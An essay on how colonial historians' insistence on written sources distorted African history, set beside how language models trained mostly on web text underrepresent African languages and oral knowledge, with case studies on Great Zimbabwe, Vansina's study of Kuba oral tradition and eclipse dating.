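# Colonial History Writing, Oral Tradition and the Representation of Africa in Language Models

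## Background on historical sources and training text

Colonial historiography is the writing of African history under European rule, mostly by Europeans and from European documents. Many of these historians held that only written documents count as evidence of the past, and that societies without them therefore had no history. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also depend on writing. Developers train them mainly on text from the web, very little of which is in African languages. Historians and developers both start with a selection of records, and what it omits can affect what they produce.

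### From a surviving record to a history

A source is anything left over or handed down from the past that a historian can use as evidence, such as a letter, a tax roll, a ruined house or a song. The Burkinabè historian Joseph Ki-Zerbo, in *The Oral Tradition as a Source of African History* (1969), compared the historian to a detective, who collects written evidence but also examines objects, bloodstains and cinders. Some good sources come from people who did not intend to leave evidence. Ki-Zerbo gave the example of the ruins of Pompeii, which he thought were more convincing evidence of daily life than any contemporary's description.

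An archive is a collection of sources that a person or institution has kept and organized. Much source material never reaches one. The Oral History Association, a professional body for people who record interviews about the past, allows an interview to be archived only if this is legal and ethical and both the interviewer and the narrator have agreed in writing, and some communities decide against archiving. Other records survive for centuries before a historian opens them. Ki-Zerbo mentioned nearly 150 unpublished manuscripts about Africa that Morocco had gathered, and thousands of European documents, some of them medieval, that historians of Africa had yet to use.

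A history is written from sources but usually contains statements that appear in none of them. To write one, a historian has to ask who made each record and for whom, how it reached the present, when the events took place, and whether independent evidence supports it. These questions apply to written records as much as spoken ones. Ki-Zerbo noted that scribes make mistakes, some deliberate, and that the standard translation of the medieval Arabic geographer al-Bakri was out of date on the names of places and people because its translator knew neither Soninke nor Berber.

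Elders among the Gogo people of central Tanzania tell of villagers who fled a famine and asked for food at a British administrative post and from the merchants of a small railway town. They got none, and camped for the night in a dry gully under the tracks. A rainstorm filled the gully and they all drowned. *Oral Traditions*, an encyclopaedia entry by a historian who collected 25 versions of the story, reports that all but one put the deaths between 1917 and 1919, during the worst famine the Gogo remember. The exception came from a man who had been a chief in the colonial period. He insisted that the drowning happened in a later famine, and said he had known the dead and could name them.

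The historian believed the chief, who had direct knowledge, over the twenty-four other versions. Those versions were still useful as evidence of how Gogo people had come to explain colonial rule. In their telling, they were conquered by Europeans, exploited through a growing market and finally hit by bad weather. Over the years, they had come to attach the story to the famine that best fitted this explanation. A district officer's report may likewise be excellent evidence of what the officer thought, even if it is poor evidence of what villagers thought.

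Histories and training corpora both rely on sources that somebody has already filtered. In *For Oral Tradition (But Not Against Braudel)*, the historian Jan Vansina (1978) answered a critic who wanted historians to give up oral traditions, partly because they are selective. Vansina agreed that they are, but replied that all written sources are selective too, including the critic's own article. Historians who threw out every selective source would have nothing left to work with. They can instead find out how a given source is selective and remember that it leaves things out. Source selection here means any rule or process, deliberate or not, that determines which records enter a history or a training corpus.

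### Oral tradition, oral history and folklore

Oral tradition consists of accounts of the past that people pass on by word of mouth beyond the generation that witnessed the events. Ki-Zerbo's definition required both spoken witness and transmission. He remarked that insults exchanged at home do not qualify because nobody would want to repeat them.

Oral history is testimony from living people about events in their own lifetime. Researchers normally collect it through interviews, and the Oral History Association uses the term for both the interviewing and the resulting recording. In the Tanzanian case, the old chief gave oral history, while the story the other elders told had become oral tradition. A single recording can contain both, for example if a woman talking about her own life repeats what her grandmother said about the founding of the village.

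Folklore overlaps with both. The word covers tales, songs and sayings, and also the scholarly study of them, which in nineteenth-century Europe was closely tied to the search for the "true" culture of each nation. Folklorists compare plots and forms across societies and often leave aside whether the events took place, which is what historians want to know. The epic of Sundiata, founder of the medieval empire of Mali, can therefore be literature for one scholar and evidence for another. To use it as evidence, a historian must first turn a performance into something that can be checked. Vansina's later book *Oral Tradition as History* (1985) discusses this step, in which a tradition becomes a record, a testimony or a text to which the ordinary rules of textual criticism apply.

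The Malian writer Amadou Hampaté Bâ thought that outsiders defined oral tradition far too narrowly. In *The Living Tradition*, a chapter of UNESCO's *General History of Africa*, he included religion, natural science and craft training as well as stories about the past. Griots, the hereditary musicians and praise-singers of West Africa, were only some of the tradition's keepers. Others were the people Bambara speakers call *doma*, or knowers, and a single *doma* might be learned in medicinal plants, soils, the stars and the history of the region. Historical accounts are therefore only part, perhaps a small part, of these communities' oral knowledge.

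Many African societies used speech and writing side by side. Hampaté Bâ described a great *doma* named Latif who also read and wrote Arabic. Mahmoud Kati, to whom Ki-Zerbo attributes the *Tarikh el-Fettach*, a chronicle of the Songhay empire, said he would rely on both written and oral documents. Scribes in the kingdom of Aksum, in today's Ethiopia and Eritrea, recorded the deeds of rulers in stone during the first millennium. Europe also mixed the two. According to Ki-Zerbo, the great majority of Europeans could not write until about the thirteenth century. Cultures were oral to different degrees, and African societies differed in who could write, in which language, and which matters people thought fit to leave to memory.

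### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. Developers begin by assembling a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which the model first learns language and facts, and filtering out duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, note that these corpora typically come from the web, and that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a widely used collection of web text in languages other than English.

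Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models process text as tokens, and developers measure the size of a corpus in them. A common English word is usually a single token, while a name such as Ouagadougou may take several.

The next stage is pretraining. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Mali is Bamako". After "is", the model gives the correct continuation some probability *p*, and the training procedure calculates a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9, and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns that Bamako is the capital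 of Mali because this helps it predict text, without anyone entering the fact by hand.

After pretraining, a model can continue a passage but does not answer questions reliably. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on preferences. Human raters, or other models following written guidelines, compare answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This later stage uses far less text than pretraining, and it changes how a model answers more than it adds to the facts the model can draw on. Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer, which helps when the information is already online in a form that a search can find.

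Facts that people seldom write down are hard for a model to learn because training adds up penalties over the whole corpus. A fact that appears on fifty thousand pages influences the parameters fifty thousand times, in many different wordings. A fact on a single page has little influence, and later adjustments may erase it. An oral tradition that nobody has transcribed has no influence. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), a test of what models know about Nigeria, cites earlier experiments in which recall dropped sharply for people and things that are less popular online. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that format probably matters too, because Nigeria's official statistics are public but sit in tables inside PDF reports, while pretraining corpora consist mostly of running prose. They have not tested this explanation directly, though it fits the way pretraining works.

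A historian can find a single manuscript in one library, judge it trustworthy and build a chapter on it. Pretraining has no comparable step, apart from any filtering the developers did beforehand, so what a model learns depends largely on how often a claim appears in the training text. If all 25 versions of the Gogo story were on the web, with nothing to explain why the chief should be believed, a model trained on them would most likely give the date in the other 24.

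### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for a model to learn from, however many people speak it. Researchers often use the label more loosely. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of language resources, counted 4,789 research papers that describe a language as low-resource or something similar, and found no consistent definition based on number of speakers or how secure the language is. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reports a close reading of 150 such papers. Their reasons for using the label included poverty, a language's exclusion from schools, a shortage of trained experts, missing software and how much say speakers had in what others built for them. Data was the most common criterion, but the papers usually meant labelled data, which is text that people have annotated for a particular task. Only a small share pointed to a lack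 of text online.

Hausa, spoken in northern Nigeria, Niger and neighbouring countries, shows that a "low-resource" language can have many speakers. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on African languages, estimates 77 million, and *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) estimates 80 to 100 million. Hausa has a fairly standardised spelling, and Hausa authors were writing it in Arabic script before colonial rule. Yet Hausa and the other Nigerian languages that Afolabi and colleagues studied have ten to a thousand times fewer Wikipedia articles than high-resource languages with as many speakers.

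Research attention also follows population poorly. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* lists 73 papers on Hausa and 204 on Amharic, which has 20 million fewer speakers, and attributes such differences to institutional support, available data and language policy. Having more speakers does help somewhat. The Hausa survey found more than 60 datasets, models and tests for Hausa and 18 for Fongbe, although Fongbe, with about two million speakers, has far more per speaker.

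A shortage of data and a reliance on oral tradition are separate conditions, as Hausa's written past shows, but they can reinforce each other. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* quotes Feldman and Coto-Solano on Indigenous communities where the data that speakers value most comes from elders, who may have the least access to digital communication. In that case, the people who know most about the past are the least likely to put their knowledge online, where web crawlers could collect it.

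### The question

Colonial histories misrepresented African societies by selecting sources according to what was written and available, and language models may do the same. Separate evidence is needed to show that models make errors about African history, what causes those errors, and whether they resemble those in colonial histories. A model could get African history wrong for reasons unrelated to the texts its developers collected, or because its sources are thin, without repeating anything colonial historians believed.

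## The colonial rule that history begins with writing

The argument that precolonial Africa had no history has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Historians can know the past only through written documents.
2. Africa south of the Sahara produced no written documents before Europeans arrived.
3. Africa south of the Sahara therefore has no history from before Europeans arrived.

The first premise is the written-source rule. The conclusion is ambiguous, because "history" can mean either past events or historians' accounts of them. If it means an account, the conclusion follows from the premises, but it means only that nobody can find out about Africa's past, however eventful it may have been. If it means events, the conclusion does not follow, because a lack of letters and annals does not show that nobody founded a state, fought a war or changed religion. To show that, the argument needs a further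 premise, that people who do things worth recording also write them down.

New kinds of evidence could persuade a historian who thinks Africa's past is unknowable, but they would do less to persuade one who has already decided that nothing happened there.

### From Hegel to Trevor-Roper

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel lectured on world history in Berlin in the 1820s, and editors published the lectures, *The Philosophy of History*, in 1837, six years after he died. Hegel divided Africa into three parts: the north coast, which he attached to Europe; the Nile valley, which he connected with Asia; and "Africa proper", the land south of the Sahara. In J. Sibree's English translation, Africa is "no historical part of the World" and has "no movement or development to exhibit". Another translation, which Ki-Zerbo quotes in UNESCO's *General History of Africa*, has "not a historical continent".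 Hegel excluded some of the continent's best-documented societies from this judgement by assigning Carthage to Asia as a Phoenician colony and holding that Egypt did not belong to the "African Spirit".

Hegel admitted that Europeans knew almost nothing about the African interior. Armed groups had come down from it in the sixteenth century, and he conceded that nobody knew whether some internal movement had caused this. A few pages later, he nevertheless concluded that there was no movement at all. His evidence came from missionaries and travellers, and he was not strict about it. He seems to have accepted oral tradition when it described savagery, since he repeated a "tradition" about a vanished state of women whose ruler had pounded her own son in a mortar.

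Hegel also had a theory of why some peoples lack history. He thought that a state with general laws both produces events of lasting importance and needs a record of them, so historical deeds and written narratives appear together. Peoples without annals were "destitute of objective history" even if their past had been full of migrations and revolutions. He held that such records had never been possible, and rejected the idea that they had been lost by accident. He needed this premise to conclude that these peoples lacked history and not just surviving records. For Hegel, then, the absence of documents was a sign that there had been no state. He did not think writing was sufficient for history, however. India had ancient religious books, poetry and law codes, but he denied that it had a history because he believed caste had frozen its social life.

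The written-source rule owes more to the historical profession that took shape in nineteenth-century Germany. Its best-known figure was Leopold von Ranke, who worked from archives. According to an article on the History News Network, modern scientific history began with his sceptical approach to written documents, and Vansina later applied the same scepticism to oral traditions. Ranke's method therefore does not require historians to reject unwritten evidence. But Ki-Zerbo says the German school went on to claim that history could properly be based only on written sources.

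A. P. Newton, who held the Rhodes chair of imperial history in London, applied this claim to Africa in the early 1920s. He said the continent had "no history before the coming of the Europeans" because "History only begins when men take to writing". He left "primitive custom" to archaeologists, linguists and anthropologists. His rule is closer to a definition of history than to a finding about Africa. Margery Perham, an Oxford authority on colonial administration, drew the same inference in 1951 when she described most of the continent as "without writing and so without history" (quoted in Okia, *Hegel's Ghost*, 2025).

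The most famous version of this rule came from Hugh Trevor-Roper, Regius Professor of Modern History at Oxford. According to Ellis (2006), in a review of Finn Fuglestad's *The Ambiguities of History*, Trevor-Roper gave a series of lectures at Sussex University in 1963, which BBC television broadcast and which later appeared in a magazine and a book. Quotations of the key passage vary, probably because there were several versions. An essay in The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that there is no African history at present, and "only the history of the Europeans in Africa". History News Network's *Historical Society* quotes the weaker claim that there is "none, or very little".

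Trevor-Roper accepted that things had happened in Africa. As the essay in The New York Review of Books points out, he immediately added that he did not deny that people in "dark countries" had political life and culture, which might interest sociologists and anthropologists. But he held that history is a "purposive movement", which we study to learn how we came to be where we are. Since European techniques and ideas dominated the modern world, he saw little to learn from what he called the "unrewarding gyrations of barbarous tribes". Because his complaint was about relevance, a newly discovered archive would not have answered it unless he also came to believe that the events it recorded had led somewhere important.

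Of Hegel, Newton and Trevor-Roper, only Newton bases his position entirely on the absence of writing, though critics often quote the three together as if they had made the same claim.

### African writing before colonial rule

The second premise is false. Okia dates the Meroitic script of ancient Nubia, in today's Sudan, to about 200 BCE, and Ge'ez writing in Ethiopia and Eritrea to the second or third century CE. Ethiopian authors wrote first in Ge'ez and later in Amharic, and their works include chronicles of the wars of the fourteenth-century emperor Amda Sion. European scholars knew this literature long before Newton. Ki-Zerbo notes that in the seventeenth century the missionaries Pedro Paez and Manoel de Almeida, and after them the orientalist Job Ludolf, used Ethiopian texts to write histories of the country.

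Elsewhere the usual language of scholarship was Arabic. Authors in Timbuktu wrote two celebrated chronicles in the seventeenth century, the *Tarikh al-Sudan* and Mahmoud Kati's *Tarikh el-Fettach*. The *Kilwa Chronicle*, from the fifteenth or sixteenth century, describes the founding of a Swahili port in what is now Tanzania. The *Kano Chronicle*, about a Hausa city in northern Nigeria, dates from the nineteenth century. The Kilwa and Kano chronicles are mostly compilations of older oral traditions. Africans also wrote Hausa, Swahili, Fulfulde and other African languages in Arabic script, a practice known as Ajami. Okia puts the number of privately held manuscripts in Timbuktu alone at over 100,000.

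A weaker version of the premise, that writing was scarce in much of precolonial Africa, is true. Okia accepts that most communities south of the Sahara were not literate before the late nineteenth century. The essay in The New York Review of Books concedes that sources for precolonial Africa are thin compared with those Trevor-Roper had for the English Reformation. The African documents also come disproportionately from Ethiopia, the Sahel and the Swahili coast, and from royal courts and Muslim scholars. A historian who read all of them but used no other sources would know a good deal about Songhay but very little about farmers in the equatorial forest. The example of Timbuktu therefore refutes the claim that Africa had no writing, but not the rule that history begins with writing.

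European sailors, traders and missionaries had also written about Africa's coasts since the fifteenth century. In the eighteenth, the slave traders Robert Norris and Archibald Dalzel published accounts of the West African kingdom of Dahomey, and Dalzel called his book a *History of Dahomey*. A few decades later, Hegel used Dahomey as an example of a society without political order.

Two books by African clergymen show how selectively historians applied the rule. Carl Christian Reindorf published his history of the Gold Coast and Asante, in today's Ghana, in 1895. Samuel Johnson finished *The History of the Yorubas* in 1897, but it was not printed until 1921. *African history of hit and myths* (Times Higher Education, 1995) reports the Nigerian scholar G. Akin Akinola's view that mission-trained historians like these feared their peoples' past would be forgotten unless someone wrote it down.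 They wrote in English and in a form that European historians could recognise. Joseph C. Miller remarks in a note to *History and Africa/Africa and History* (1999), his presidential address to the American Historical Association, that Europeans did not take such efforts seriously. Ki-Zerbo considers both books reliable and still essential.

Johnson's book is from 1897, not 1700, and his evidence for the earlier period was oral, as a defender of the rule could point out. But the French scholar Hubert Deschamps observed in *Toward a History of Africa* (1962) that Herodotus and Gregory of Tours had also relied on spoken inquiry and oral tradition, and European historians had not discarded either of them.

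### Omission, outside founders and unchanging tribes

The most direct result was that histories left out Africa or its peoples. The *Cambridge Modern History*, from the early twentieth century, did not cover Africa at all. The *Cambridge History of the British Empire* gave it one volume out of eight, on South Africa and its settlers, and only the introductory chapter, by an anthropologist, was about African peoples. Christopher Prior, in *Writing Another Continent's History*, examined British histories published between 1880 and 1939 and found that they usually had little about life before the British came. One was a 1929 history of the British in tropical Africa by the Cambridge fellow Ifor Evans. He praised George Maclean, an early governor on the Gold Coast, for extending British claims inland, and justified this partly by the number of Africans who brought disputes to the governor's court.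 Evans wrote for trainee colonial officers, who would have learned about African institutions from him mainly as "barbaric" practices that British rule had improved on.

Writers who did discuss earlier African achievements often credited them to outsiders. The Hamitic hypothesis was a group of theories that claimed "Hamites", supposedly a lighter-skinned people from the Middle East or northern Africa, had brought cattle, kingship and civilisation to the rest of the continent. The name comes from Ham, a son of Noah in the Bible. In *Africanising African history* (2021), Larissa Schulte Nordholt describes how Europeans had long used the curse on Ham's son Canaan to justify enslaving Africans. After Napoleon's 1798 invasion drew attention to Egypt's monuments, scholars reworked the story to make the ancient Egyptians white. The anthropologist C. G. Seligman gave the theory its standard form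 in *Races of Africa* (1930), where he wrote: "The civilizations of Africa are the civilizations of the Hamites".

Miller explains why the theory was attractive. European explorers and armies met capable leaders, strong military opponents and impressive buildings in Africa, none of which fitted a racial ranking that put black people near the bottom. They kept the ranking and supposed that white migrants had arrived long ago and that their influence had since faded. The theory was very hard to disprove, because its supporters could treat any African achievement as a remnant of the Hamites and any lack of achievement as confirmation that Africans could do little without them. The archaeologist Richard Palmer looked as far away as Tripoli and Yemen for what had driven the history of Nigeria's peoples.

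The linguist Joseph Greenberg showed that "Hamitic" was meaningful only as a classification of languages. His example was the Hausa, farmers who spoke a "Hamitic" language but were ruled by Fulani herders, who spoke a Niger-Congo language. The Hamitic hypothesis would have predicted the opposite, with Hamitic herders ruling black farmers. The hypothesis also affected politics in Rwanda, where missionaries and scholars treated the social difference between the Tutsi court and the Hutu peasantry as racial. Schulte Nordholt describes the consequences as devastating.

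The third error was to picture Africans as living in tribes that never changed. Hegel had written of Africans that "such have they always been". Historians like Newton then left African custom to anthropologists, who had little interest in change. Between 1930 and 1950 the leading figures in British anthropology, Bronisław Malinowski and A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, promoted detailed studies of how a society worked at the time of the research. Ki-Zerbo calls the results very thorough but purely descriptive. A reader could easily assume that a practice recorded in 1930 had existed for centuries, because the anthropologists did not ask when it began.

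The history of the Mossi, in today's Burkina Faso, does not fit the older picture of African peoples as closed, timeless groups. Bands of horsemen moved in gradually, married into the groups they met, and left religious duties over the land to local chiefs. Even Ubri, the great Mossi conqueror, had mixed ancestry. The *General History of Africa* banned the word "tribe", except for some areas of North Africa, partly to avoid suggesting that picture. It still appealed to sympathetic writers such as Deschamps, who wanted Europeans to study African history but thought that many forest peoples had changed "almost imperceptibly".

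### Great Zimbabwe

Perham's 1951 article also described most of Africa as almost without stone houses. The ancestors of today's Shona people built the stone-walled city of Great Zimbabwe, in the south of the country now named after it, between about the eleventh and fifteenth centuries. The outer wall of its largest enclosure is about 250 metres around and up to 11 metres high, and the masons used no mortar.

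The German explorer Carl Mauch reached the ruins in 1871 and connected them with the Queen of Sheba. Part of his evidence was a piece of wood from a doorway, a local hardwood that he took for cedar from Lebanon. In 1891 the English antiquarian Theodore Bent excavated with support from Cecil Rhodes's company, which had occupied the territory the year before, and concluded that the builders had come from Arabia. Others credited the Phoenicians, a theory that Schulte Nordholt treats as a variation on the Hamitic hypothesis. Richard Hall, whom the authorities made curator in 1902, then cleared away large amounts of soil that he regarded as the debris of later African occupation, destroying much of the evidence that could have dated the walls.

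In 1905 the British Association for the Advancement of Science sent David Randall-MacIver, an archaeologist who had worked in Egypt. He dug through the floors of houses inside the walls and recorded what lay beneath them. A floor can't be older than an object buried under it, so imported objects of known date helped him date the floors. Randall-MacIver found local pottery, similar to what people in the area still made, along with medieval imports such as Chinese porcelain. He found no evidence of an ancient Near Eastern settlement. He concluded that the builders were African and the buildings medieval.

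Hall replied with a long book, and many white settlers still believed that foreigners had built the site. The British Association sent a second archaeologist, Gertrude Caton-Thompson, in 1929. She chose a part of the site that earlier diggers had left mostly undisturbed, so that she could relate objects to walls and floors with more confidence. She dated the start of the settlement some centuries earlier than Randall-MacIver had, but agreed that it was African and medieval.

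Official attitudes to Great Zimbabwe's origins varied over time. Government archaeologists excavated the site again in 1958, and one of them, the Surveyor of Monuments Anthony Whitty, spoke on Zimbabwe's place in prehistory at the University College of Rhodesia and Nyasaland's *Conference on the Study and Teaching of History* (1959). Political pressure increased after Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence in 1965. Officials wanted guidebooks and displays to give theories of foreign origin equal standing, and Peter Garlake, the senior inspector of monuments, left the country in 1970 after objecting. Archaeologists had published evidence for African builders more than sixty years before he left.

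### How much the source rule explains

The written-source rule does not explain why colonial writers attributed Great Zimbabwe to Phoenicians. Neither the builders nor the supposed Phoenicians left documents, so a historian who followed the rule consistently would have declined to name any builder. Supporters of the Hamitic hypothesis also broke the rule when they described ancient migrations in detail without a single document from the migrants. These writers were willing to reconstruct an unwritten past provided that the main actors were not black.

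Prior reaches a similar conclusion about British historians. He accepts that their silence was partly due to a shortage of sources, especially as they considered oral testimony a matter for anthropologists. But he gives more weight to their lack of interest, which he attributes to a view of African societies as racially inferior, and he contrasts this with what they wrote about precolonial India. India had far more texts, so the comparison does not fully separate lack of interest from lack of sources. The treatment of Johnson and Reindorf is better evidence of lack of interest, since their books were available in English.

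The rule did have an effect of its own. Miller reports that after the Second World War, European universities had fewer doubts about whether Africans could have a history, but still hesitated strongly over the lack of acceptable evidence. In 1959 the American anthropologist G. P. Murdock called indigenous oral traditions "completely undependable", yet the same book, as Deschamps describes it, argued for a millet-growing civilisation on the upper Niger thousands of years before Christ. Murdock credited West Africans with a major early achievement but still rejected their own accounts of the past.

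Racial theory therefore better explains who received credit and why historians ignored African writing they could have used. The written-source rule explains more about how the neglect lasted, because it gave historians a professional reason to leave precolonial Africa alone that people could accept without believing in racial hierarchy. There were also practical causes. Deschamps noted that professional historians did not go to Africa, and many of the historians Prior studied supported the empire and wanted to write about what it had done.

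### The colonial library

The Congolese philosopher V. Y. Mudimbe used the term "colonial library" for the body of writing about Africa by explorers, missionaries, administrators and anthropologists. In *The Invention of Africa* (1988) he argued that later authors took their categories as well as their information from this writing, and that African scholars often relied on those categories even when attacking colonial rule. For example, a writer might reject the library's insults and still use its idea of what a civilisation is.

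W. E. B. Du Bois, the African American historian, ran into this difficulty early in the twentieth century. His book *The Negro* presented medieval African kingdoms as comparable to European ones and blamed their decline on European and Muslim slave trading rather than racial inferiority. But Miller points out that Du Bois still measured Africa by states, armies and monuments, as European historians did, and accepted that its culture had stagnated since 1600. His account of the more recent past was mostly about what outsiders did.

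UNESCO's *General History of Africa*, a project that began in 1964 to write the continent's history from within, faced a related problem. Schulte Nordholt read the committee members' reviews of one another's chapters and found that Hamites and similar migrants kept appearing in the drafts. Ivan Hrbek, co-editor of the fourth volume, was exasperated by accounts of peoples who arrived from Arabia or Egypt, founded a dynasty and then vanished. He wanted to remove them "even if some traditional accounts tend to support it". His frustration is understandable, but a claim with colonial associations can still be true in a particular case. Hrbek and his fellow editor Djibril Tamsir Niane accepted that outside influences had mattered, and asked for proper research to support claims about them.

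Finn Fuglestad, a Norwegian historian, made a more general criticism of the historians who had answered Trevor-Roper by insisting that Africa's past was full of purposive movement. He thought they had accepted Trevor-Roper's definition of history and implied that some other people had none. They might instead have asked how earlier Africans understood their own place in time. Ellis largely agreed that historians of Africa had neglected such questions. But he also cited a point from Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian of South Asia, that Europe's intellectual heritage no longer belongs to Europe alone. If so, an idea's European origin is not enough to show that it misrepresents Africa.

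The colonial library also preserved things that would otherwise have been lost. Colonial officials had reason to study the past because they needed to know how different peoples and institutions were related. Some did careful work, and Ki-Zerbo praises several for their objectivity, or at least for the accuracy of their material. In Madagascar, the missionary R. P. Callet compiled a large collection of traditions about the history and customs of the Merina people, first published in 1873, which Deschamps called incomparable.

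Maurice Delafosse, a French administrator, went well beyond the written-source rule in *Haut-Sénégal-Niger* (1912) by combining local traditions with Arabic documents. Deschamps considered the book the first important reconstruction of the history of the western Sudan, the region south of the Sahara that includes today's Mali. But Delafosse also credited Judaeo-Syrian migrants in it with founding the empire of Ghana.

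## Oral tradition as historical evidence

In 1961, two years after Murdock dismissed African traditions as undependable, Jan Vansina published *De la tradition orale*, a handbook for deciding which parts of such traditions a historian could rely on. Vansina had trained as a medievalist in Belgium and then collected traditions in the Kuba kingdom, in the south of today's Democratic Republic of the Congo, in the 1950s. In the handbook, he asked much the same questions of spoken accounts that medievalists asked of manuscripts.

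The rule that only written sources counted as historical evidence had excluded king lists, genealogies, praise poems, origin stories and the precedents that elders cited in land disputes. In much of Africa, these are the only accounts of earlier centuries that come from the people whose history they record.

### Vansina's method

The historian first identifies the type of tradition, because different types preserve different things. People learn a song or a royal greeting word for word, and may go on repeating words they no longer understand. A storyteller keeps the plot but chooses new words each time, so the wording of a story is seldom old. In *The Power of Systematic Doubt in Historical Enquiry*, Vansina gives the example of a term in the Kuba royal salutation that meant nothing to the Kuba. It turned out to be a word from Mongo, a language from further north, with a meaning that suited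 the occasion.

The next step is to reconstruct the chain of transmission: who is speaking, who taught them, and who taught that person. Five elders who all learned a story from the same court historian count as one witness, however closely their accounts agree. Editors of medieval texts reason the same way when they find that several manuscripts are copies of one original.

The historian then compares variants. Vansina had more than a thousand Kuba traditions, many in several versions. Where accounts of the Kuba migration differed, he at first looked for a compromise, as standard historical method recommended, but he later decided that this was a mistake. The Kuba had an ideal of how a migration should go, and their cosmology favoured one direction, a preference that also affected how they laid out settlements and performed rituals. Averaging several versions that all follow the same ideal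 does not bring a historian closer to what happened. The Kuba may have favoured that direction because their ancestors really had come from there, but Vansina could find no way to tell.

Vansina also asked whose interest each version served. He concluded that the Kuba considered a tradition true if their political leaders currently agreed on it, whether or not it had changed over generations. Their traditions attributed nearly everything distinctively Kuba to one king, Shyaam, who probably lived in the first half of the seventeenth century. Vansina suspected that Shyaam was credited with changes that took several reigns, because people who pass on history by word of mouth tend to attribute gradual change to a person.

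The last step is to check the tradition against other kinds of evidence. Vansina's own first attempt at this failed. In work he published from 1957 onwards, the traditions pointed to origins in the west, and other evidence seemed to agree: Bushoong, the kingdom's main language, seemed to resemble western languages most, and the Kuba traced descent through the mother, as their western neighbours did. He later wrote that these conclusions "were all wrong". A statistical comparison of vocabulary put Bushoong closer to the languages of the north, as did its grammar, and only its sounds were western. Historians also established that the Imbangala, whom the Kuba claimed to have fought in the west before migrating, had never lived there.

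Vansina then looked at where in the kingdom people used the western sounds. They were most common around the capital and weak or absent at the edges, even along the western border, where they should have been most common if the Kuba had picked them up from their neighbours. The sounds had therefore probably spread outwards from the court, as villagers copied a prestigious accent. Kuba tradition held that Shyaam had come from the west, from the area where people spoke with these sounds. The accents were independent evidence for this story, because court historians could not have shaped the speech of distant villages to fit it.

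Vansina also used European records and museum collections. A text from about 1619 describes a European who travelled two hundred Portuguese miles beyond the Kwango river and turned back because people no longer understood Kikongo, the language of the Kongo kingdom. Since the other distances in the text are correct, Vansina inferred that the traveller had reached Shyaam's home area a decade or two before Shyaam left it. Museums in Copenhagen and Stockholm have seventeenth-century pile cloth from the same area that closely resembles Kuba cloth from the 1890s. The Kuba said Shyaam had brought pile cloth with him. Vansina thought there had been a trade route, but not a busy one, because the Kuba had not adopted the western names for most market days.

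He wanted historians to try to disprove a hypothesis once they had built it. He applied this to maize, an American crop whose Kuba names suggested that it had come inland from the Atlantic coast. To have spread in the opposite direction, it would have had to travel from the coast to somewhere far to the east and then double back, and there was no evidence of such a route. He had no excavations to draw on, so he deliberately reconstructed things archaeologists could later look for, such as village layouts and pot shapes.

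The method depends on the checks being independent and correctly read. In 1957, tradition, language and custom all appeared to agree, but a historian who relied on them alone would have been wrong. Thornton points out in *Mwene Muji* (2024) that Vansina also missed some of the written evidence. Vansina identified the Lower Kasai, west of the Kuba, as a likely home of complex societies, but did not realise that sixteenth-century sources had mentioned a large empire there. Thornton used those sources and a critical reading of oral tradition to argue that the empire was real and old.

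### Dating a Kuba reign by an eclipse

Most traditions put events in order without giving dates. A story about an eclipse can supply one, because astronomers can calculate when and where past eclipses were visible.

The Hungarian ethnographer Emil Torday visited the Kuba capital in 1908 and wrote down the list of kings. The elders told him that nothing remarkable had happened in the reign of the ninety-eighth king, Bo Kama Bomanchala, except that one day at noon the sun went out. Torday later identified this with the eclipse of 30 March 1680. According to solar-eclipse.info's *Ilebo, Democratic Republic of the Congo*, that eclipse was total for five and a quarter minutes at Ilebo, a river port near Kuba country, with the sun almost overhead. This agrees with the time of day in the elders' account.

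The eclipse date also helps to date other reigns. The online *List of kings of Kuba* puts the 109th king at about 1785, eleven places and 105 years after the eclipse, which gives an average of about nine and a half years per reign. Shyaam is the 93rd king, five places before the eclipse. Five reigns of that length take 48 years, so he would have come to power in about 1632. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Kingdoms of the Savanna* gives about 1625. The closeness of the two dates is only limited support for the estimate, because historians used the eclipse to estimate the dates of Kuba kings, as a timeline by the Metropolitan Museum of Art explains.

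One reason for doubt is that Torday searched only the second half of the seventeenth century and the start of the eighteenth, so he could not have found an eclipse outside the period he already had in mind. Another is that the match could be a coincidence. A total eclipse is visible from any one place about once in 375 years on average, so a search of sixty years would find one by chance about one time in six, which is unlikely but far from impossible. Annular eclipses, which leave a ring of sunlight, are also candidates and occur more often, but people often fail to notice them. When one passed over Bamako under light cloud in 1966, most people thought a storm was coming.

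David Henige, an American historian who became the best-known critic of oral chronology, raises a different problem in *″Day was of sudden turned into night″* (1976). He noted that the Kuba told of other miracles under the same king. Vansina thought these stories had grown up because of the eclipse, but storytellers might equally have moved an eclipse from someone else's reign to a king already known for marvels. Writers in literate societies certainly moved eclipses around. Henige cites a study in which more than 200 of about 250 eclipse reports in ancient literature were judged inaccurate or untrue, and medieval chroniclers copied eclipses from one another.

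Those writers usually moved an eclipse to a famous battle or death. Torday's elders placed theirs in a reign they considered otherwise dull, which suggests they had little reason to put it there. The date of 1680 is probably right for this king. It is less reliable for dating the others, because a missing or misplaced name would shift every estimate. Other eclipse stories are harder to use. For example, historians have suggested both 1492 and 1520 for a famous one at Biharwe, in today's Uganda.

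### King lists that stretch and shrink

In *The Chronology of Oral Tradition* (1974), Henige argued more broadly that king lists are unreliable measures of time. People shorten them by leaving out usurpers or foreign rulers, or by merging two kings of the same name, and lengthen them by listing rivals who ruled at the same time as successive kings, or by adding gods and legendary founders at the beginning. The Kuba list has 92 names before Shyaam. At nine and a half years each, these reigns would put the start of the monarchy in the eighth century, but no eclipse or document supports that date.

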